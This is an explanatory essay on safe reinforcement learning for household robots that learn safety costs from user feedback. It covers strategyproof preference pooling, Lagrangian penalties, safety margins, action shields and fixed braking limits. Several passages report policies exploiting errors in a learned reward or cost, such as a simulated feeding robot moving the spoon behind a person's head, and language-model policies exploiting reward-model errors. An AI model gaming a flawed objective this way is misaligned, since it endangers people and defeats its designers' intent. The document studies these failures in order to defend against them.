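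These experiments measured task performance, so they could not reveal a risk of using the method for safety limits. If three people in a household want the cup on their left and the fourth can see only on the right, the fourth person's answers look like sabotage. The robot could then reverse those answers and count each objection to the left side as a vote for it. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one trust value per rater cannot represent someone who is reliable about some things and not others.

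Some users lie to get what they want, for example by exaggerating how much they dislike waiting so that the robot serves them first. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make an existing method for pooling preferences almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that any method under which nobody ever gains by lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit for k raters. This is because, according to voting theory, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options, and both may suit the group badly.

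Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each person's weight for every feature of the robot's behaviour, such as speed or distance, and takes the median across people. It then picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. Suppose five people want the robot to stay 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 centimetres away. If the last person claims to want 200, the average rises from 30 to 64 but the median stays at 30.

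The most that anyone can gain by lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers each person gives, so four times as many answers roughly halve it. This requires answers that cover a wide range of behaviour and a robot that can adjust each feature independently. The paper is purely theoretical, and its goal is the highest average benefit, which could still leave one person at risk. For example, a robot that keeps the median of the distances people asked for comes too close for nearly half of them.

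No formula can reliably distinguish a liar from an honest person with unusual needs, because both disagree consistently with everyone else. Safety limits may not require this distinction. If someone asks the robot to keep further from their own body, complying wastes at most some time, even if they are lying. But granting a request to let the robot come closer to other people could get someone hurt. The robot could therefore let each user tighten the limit around themselves without question, and loosen it around another person only if that person agrees.

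## Turning an estimated cost into safe behaviour

User feedback can give a robot an estimate of how bad each moment of a delivery is. The robot then needs a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the estimated cost within the threshold. However, the search for that policy favours any high-reward behaviour that the estimate wrongly rates as safe.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

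The most common way to search, the Lagrangian method, combines reward and cost in a single quantity:

L = J_R − λ (J_C − d)

J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost, d is the threshold and λ is the penalty weight. Choosing such weights by hand rarely works when there are several limits, as the first section explained. The Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training by alternating two updates. One changes the policy slightly in the direction that increases J_R − λJ_C. The other changes the weight:

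λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

where η sets the size of the step. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the threshold and falls when the cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ a learned price of violating the constraint.

Suppose the threshold is 5 seconds near the person's hand per delivery, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. Under the best policy for a given λ, the robot would spend 20 − 10λ seconds near the hand (or none, if that is negative). Each round of training moves the robot's time near the hand halfway to that figure.

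| Round | Seconds near the hand | Weight after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 5.9 | 1.41 |

The right weight is 1.5, at which the best policy spends exactly 5 seconds near the hand. Training reaches that weight after one round, but the policy has not yet adapted to it, so the weight keeps rising. The robot then becomes overcautious, so the weight falls too far, and in round 9 the cost is above the threshold again. The swings get smaller in later rounds.

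Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace this overshoot to the weight, which only accumulates past violations. They add one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising. This damped the swings in their simulations.

Later results are less encouraging. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the simple update with a version of this remedy on eight simulated tasks, at two thresholds each. Averaged over ten training runs, the simple update met the threshold in 12 of the 16 cases and the remedy in nine. They tried the remedy at only one setting, without the term for rising cost, so better tuning might have helped. They also found that the effect of a stricter threshold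 on reward varies within a single task. In the Circle task, lowering the allowed cost to about 20 reduced reward only a little, but lowering it further reduced reward a lot.

### What the Lagrangian method does not promise

In the example, the robot spent 20 seconds near the hand, then 12.5, then 6.3, before it first met the threshold. If it trains in somebody's kitchen, it actually makes these deliveries there. Stooke and colleagues point out that the proofs of convergence assume the penalty's weight changes more slowly than the policy, so the robot may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

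The method doesn't ensure that any single run is safe either, even after training, because the threshold applies to the average. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training for a simulated car that had to reach a goal. With a Lagrangian method, the average cost was 16.65, but a tenth of the runs had a cost of 51 or more. The paper's own method gives the policy its remaining cost budget for the current run, so the robot can change its behaviour once the budget is used up. At least 99% of its runs had no cost, and the task score fell only from 2.91 to 2.81. The overall average cost was still 0.22, so the rare bad runs must have had an average cost of at least 22.

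Results also differ from one training run to the next. In one test by Spoor and colleagues, a simulated body had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and the cost threshold was 25. The average cost was 16.76, but the standard deviation was 28.28, which is possible only if the cost was sometimes well above 25. They ask whether engineers should train with a stricter threshold than they need. In all these tests a program supplied the true cost, whereas a household robot would have only an estimate.

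### Why optimisation magnifies error

Suppose a robot can choose between 100 policies, and the cost threshold is 5. Ninety of them reach past the person's hand, with a reward of 10 and a true cost of 8. The other ten go round the hand, with a reward of 7 and a true cost of 4. The robot's cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. On average, it correctly classifies 91 of the 100 policies as safe or unsafe.

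The robot then picks the policy with the highest reward among those whose estimated cost is within the threshold. About six of the ninety dangerous policies will pass by chance, and any that does ranks above every safe policy. The probability that at least one passes is 99.8%, so the robot almost always picks a dangerous policy even though the estimate is right 91% of the time.

A safety margin of two standard deviations, which means accepting only estimates of 1 or less, reduces the probability that any of the ninety dangerous policies passes to about 2%. But it also excludes most of the safe policies, and half the time none of the ten passes. The margin also fails if the robot considers many more policies, because with 9,000 dangerous candidates the probability that at least one passes rises to 88%. Training a neural network tries out a great many policies, but similar policies tend to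 share the same errors, so the robot gets fewer independent chances than this calculation assumes.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured the effect in engineering problems such as designing a water network, where a program searched for the cheapest design that satisfied a learned constraint. A margin wide enough for about 90% of random designs was wide enough for as few as 17% of the designs the program chose. They also constructed a case in which the share of unsafe choices can be anything from 0% to 100%, however large the share of random designs the margin covers. Testing a learned cost on randomly chosen clips can therefore reveal very little about the policy the robot will end up with.

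### Behaviour that nobody has judged

Another problem is that optimisation takes the robot into situations that were missing from the feedback. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to feed a person with a spoon. The robot learned its reward from 52,326 program-generated comparisons, and this reward correctly predicted 97.6% of new comparisons. But the policy trained on it moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and sometimes behind it.

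In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from the front. If its position is measured in centimetres in front of the mouth, smaller numbers were better in almost every comparison. The robot therefore learned to make the number as small as possible, but the smallest numbers are not at the mouth, which is at 0, because positions behind the head are negative. The learned reward gave this policy an average total of 277, against 124 for a policy trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, the first policy's total was −27 and the second's was 129. Their success rates were 60% and 99%.

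A learned cost can fail in the same way. If the labelled clips only show the coffee robot passing in front of people or beside them, the network may assign zero cost to carrying the cup over someone's head. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small error on the labelled data does not guarantee a good policy, mainly because optimisation changes which situations occur. Testing on more clips from the old policy would not reveal the problem.

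### Planning against a pessimistic estimate

One defence is to train several cost models on the same feedback and distrust policies for which their estimates differ widely. Suppose the threshold is 5 and five models estimate the cost of reaching past the hand at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13. The average is 5, so a robot that uses the average would accept the policy, but one that uses the highest estimate would reject it. The second robot might instead go round the hand, a policy with estimates of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5.

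A Bayesian version uses every cost or reward function that fits the feedback, weighted by its probability. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies this to rewards, balancing the expected reward against the average over the worst cases according to the user's aversion to risk. Computing the probabilities is slow for complex robots, because it typically requires solving the whole task again for each candidate reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the method to neural-network policies, and notes that using people's preferences between demonstrations can make this computation fast.

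Pessimism can also protect a robot while it learns, if it starts with a policy known to be safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) combines an optimistic estimate of reward with a pessimistic estimate of cost. The robot uses the safe policy until it has enough data to find others whose pessimistic cost estimates are within the limit on expected cost. With high probability, no policy it uses exceeds that limit. The method works only for problems small enough to list every state and action.

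*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes a similar decision at every step. The robot may continue with its new policy only if

cost so far + pessimistic cost of finishing with the safe policy ≤ d

Suppose d is 5 and the robot has incurred a cost of 2. The robot can take its next action if doing so and then handing over to the safe policy would add at most 2.5. If the two could add 3.5, the safe policy takes over now. As the robot learns more about its surroundings, its pessimistic estimate falls, so it can hand over later. This method requires a reliable figure for the cost so far, but a robot that learned its cost from people can only estimate that too.

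*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits violations without a model of the cost. People state what rate of violations they will tolerate, and the method uses labelled runs of a safe policy to decide how much more often the new policy may take each action than the safe one does. It guarantees that the expected rate stays within the tolerance, even with limited data. However, the robot can never do anything that the safe policy had no chance of doing. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical questions and the design of biological molecules, so its value for robots is unproven.

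All these methods reduce reward somewhat, and most reduce it more when feedback is sparse. Disagreement between models reveals only errors the models don't share, so it would not expose a false belief about the brakes that every rater held.

### Asking again as the policy changes

A robot can reduce its uncertainty by showing people its current behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that common ways of choosing questions often pick clips of behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. It recommends focusing the same number of questions on current behaviour. Consistent with this, PbCRL exceeded its limit in the Goal task when it received no labels on the learning robot's own runs.

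*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied language models trained over repeated rounds of simulated feedback. The policy exploited errors in the learned reward less with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. The number of useful rounds may differ for robots.

Asking again does not by itself guarantee safety, since the next policy may exploit a new error in the estimated cost. Thind and colleagues add a guarantee by checking a sample of the decisions the optimiser returns and certifying a margin only if few enough are unsafe. With a robot, the closest equivalent would be to have people judge runs of the finished policy. If they watch 300 independent runs and correctly find all of them safe, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs are unsafe. Watching them would take just over four hours at 50 seconds per delivery. After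 any retraining, people would need to watch new runs, preferably in a simulator, because the first evidence of a danger on a real robot might be an injury.

This defence takes people's time but does not have to reduce task performance. It may improve performance, because new labels also correct false alarms about harmless behaviour that the robot still attempts.

### Changing the action before it happens

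The defences so far change the policy in the hope that its actions will be safe. A safeguard can instead check every action just before the robot carries it out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to do this. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as stopping. Projection changes the unsafe action to the closest safe one. Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions.

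Suppose the gripper can move at up to 60 centimetres per second, but the limit at its current distance from a hand is 10. A simple form of masking shrinks the whole range of speeds to fit under the limit.

| Proposed speed | Replacement by stopping | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each has a drawback. Stopping may leave the coffee undelivered. Projection gives 30 and 60 the same result, so the robot receives the same reward for both and can't learn that 60 was worse, a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls "action aliasing". Masking preserves the difference but slows down even the proposal of 5, which was already safe. (SECURE's shield is a form of replacement, since it usually substitutes an average of safe actions.)

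In simulations of a pendulum and a small quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that all three methods prevented every violation and that replacement earned the most reward on average. Training also went better when the robot received a penalty each time the safeguard intervened. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared a hard override with a Lagrangian penalty for controllers that learn how long they can wait between updates. On a simulated quadrotor, the override prevented all violations, while the violation rate with the penalty was 35.4%. The controller with the override also waited longer between updates, which was the aim.

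These guarantees depend on a model that covers everything relevant to safety, including the worst disturbances. The check may raise false alarms but must never miss a danger, and a limit learned from non-expert users can't guarantee that. If the learned limit is too loose, the safeguard will still enforce it and allow unsafe behaviour.

Collisions are easier to check, because engineers can compute them from the shape of the arm and the positions of objects. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) samples 1,024 nearby arm positions and tests each for collisions in a simulator. It uses the results to construct a region of joint angles in which, with 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of positions collide, and masks the policy's actions to keep the arm inside that region. The confidence is lower for longer sequences of actions, but still at least 95% for ten. In tests that included real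 arms, X-Safe lost less than half as much task performance as earlier safeguards. The method requires the objects' positions and assumes that they hardly move, which is reasonable for a vase but not for a person reaching for a book.

### Large pretrained robot policies

Many newer robots start with a vision-language-action model, a large network that is trained on recordings of many tasks and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Lagrangian method to make such a model safer. The model was trained in simulated homes with hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects packed close together and knives on the edge of a table.

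Engineers defined the cost with rules that return 1 when, for instance, the robot hits an obstacle it saw earlier or knocks over a fragile object beside its target. They also set the threshold at 20% of the cost incurred by a model trained only to succeed. This choice is convenient, but it is not based on what the people in a home would accept. The table gives the average total cost, with the success rate in brackets.

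| Training | Find an object | Pick it up | Fetch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 12.4 (82.2%) | 7.1 (91.2%) | 43.4 (60.5%) |
| Costs subtracted from the reward | 4.8 (75.0%) | 7.5 (91.8%) | 18.2 (45.0%) |
| SafeVLA | 1.9 (86.5%) | 0.4 (92.8%) | 8.1 (63.7%) |

SafeVLA was safer than both alternatives in every task, with no loss of success. It also stayed relatively safe when the task was impossible, with an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the model trained only to succeed. The hazards in the simulated homes were essential. After training in simple single rooms without them, the cost of finding an object was 5.0 and the success rate was 64.5%. A good cost function is therefore of limited use if the dangers it describes rarely occur in training. Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot, but only to demonstrate one pick-up task.

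*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises SafeVLA for the usual weaknesses of the Lagrangian method, such as an oscillating penalty weight and a limit that applies only to the expected cost. It trains the model to avoid states from which failure is inevitable, and gets its cost labels by grading images against a rubric. *SafeDojo* uses a learned simulator to predict the risk of collision. *VLSA* (2025) leaves the pretrained model unchanged and adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot operates. None of these costs comes from users' judgements about what is too close or too fast.

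Another group of methods filters the actions of a pretrained policy with a learned simulator, or world model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and trains a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative when the image shows a failure. It then estimates how safe the robot can remain in the future, which in its simplest form is

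V(z) = min( ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) )

where z′ is the predicted result of action a. Suppose a cup is tipping over the edge of a table. The picture shows no failure yet, so ℓ might be 0.5, but if every possible action ends in a broken cup with a value of −1, V is −1 already. The filter lets the pretrained policy act while V is safely positive, and otherwise a backup policy takes over. It can handle spills and breakages that are hard to describe in equations.

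The filter's reliability depends on the accuracy of its world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the training data never showed a robot entering a dangerous area. The world model predicted that a robot entering the area would jump instantly to a safe place, so entering seemed harmless. The remedy is to keep the robot away from states about which the model is uncertain.

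Such caution can also block safe actions. If a full cup and a half-full one look the same to the camera, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a filter calibrated to accept few failures must then reject the safe action along with the unsafe one. More feedback would not solve this unless the robot also had a better view of the cup.

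While the robot is in use, *AnySafe* (2025) lets users show the filter an image of what to avoid, much as the filter by Tabbara and colleagues accepts a written limit. Users can therefore specify which outcome to avoid, but not how often a lesser discomfort is acceptable.

### Fixed limits beneath the learned ones

None of these defences can correct a false belief that everyone shares. But engineers can measure how quickly an arm brakes, so they can set a speed limit that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. If the arm is a distance x from a hand that is keeping still, its speed v must satisfy

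v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ x

where t is the delay before it starts to brake and a is the deceleration. The arm in the earlier examples, which brakes at 2 metres per second squared, could move at 1 metre per second when it is 25 centimetres away, if it reacted instantly. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the limit is 0.82. If the hand might also move towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second until the arm stops, the limit falls to 0.44.

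The robot then follows whichever limit is stricter. If a user's feedback implies a limit of 0.2 metres per second near their hand, the robot moves at 0.2. If the feedback implies 1.5, the robot moves at 0.44, the other limit. If the learned cost misses a danger, the robot can still behave unpleasantly, but its arm cannot move too fast to stop.

Some tasks require contact. A feeding robot could not bring a spoon to someone's mouth if its arm always had to stop short of the body, so engineers would have to limit the force it can exert there. In the feeding experiment, such a limit would have restricted how hard the spoon could press, but it would not have kept the spoon from going behind the person's head.

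Fixed limits need reliable sensors and accurate measurements of the hardware. They apply regardless of what the robot has learned, but they cover only harms that engineers foresaw and can measure, which excludes most of what makes a person uneasy. They also slow every delivery, including those to people who would accept a faster arm.

Users should not be able to loosen these limits, even around themselves, because their feedback does not measure how well the brakes work. If the manufacturer fits a heavier gripper, an engineer should recalculate the speed limit, since the arm may take longer to stop. A year without complaints would not justify raising the limit, because perhaps nobody reached for a book at the wrong moment that year.
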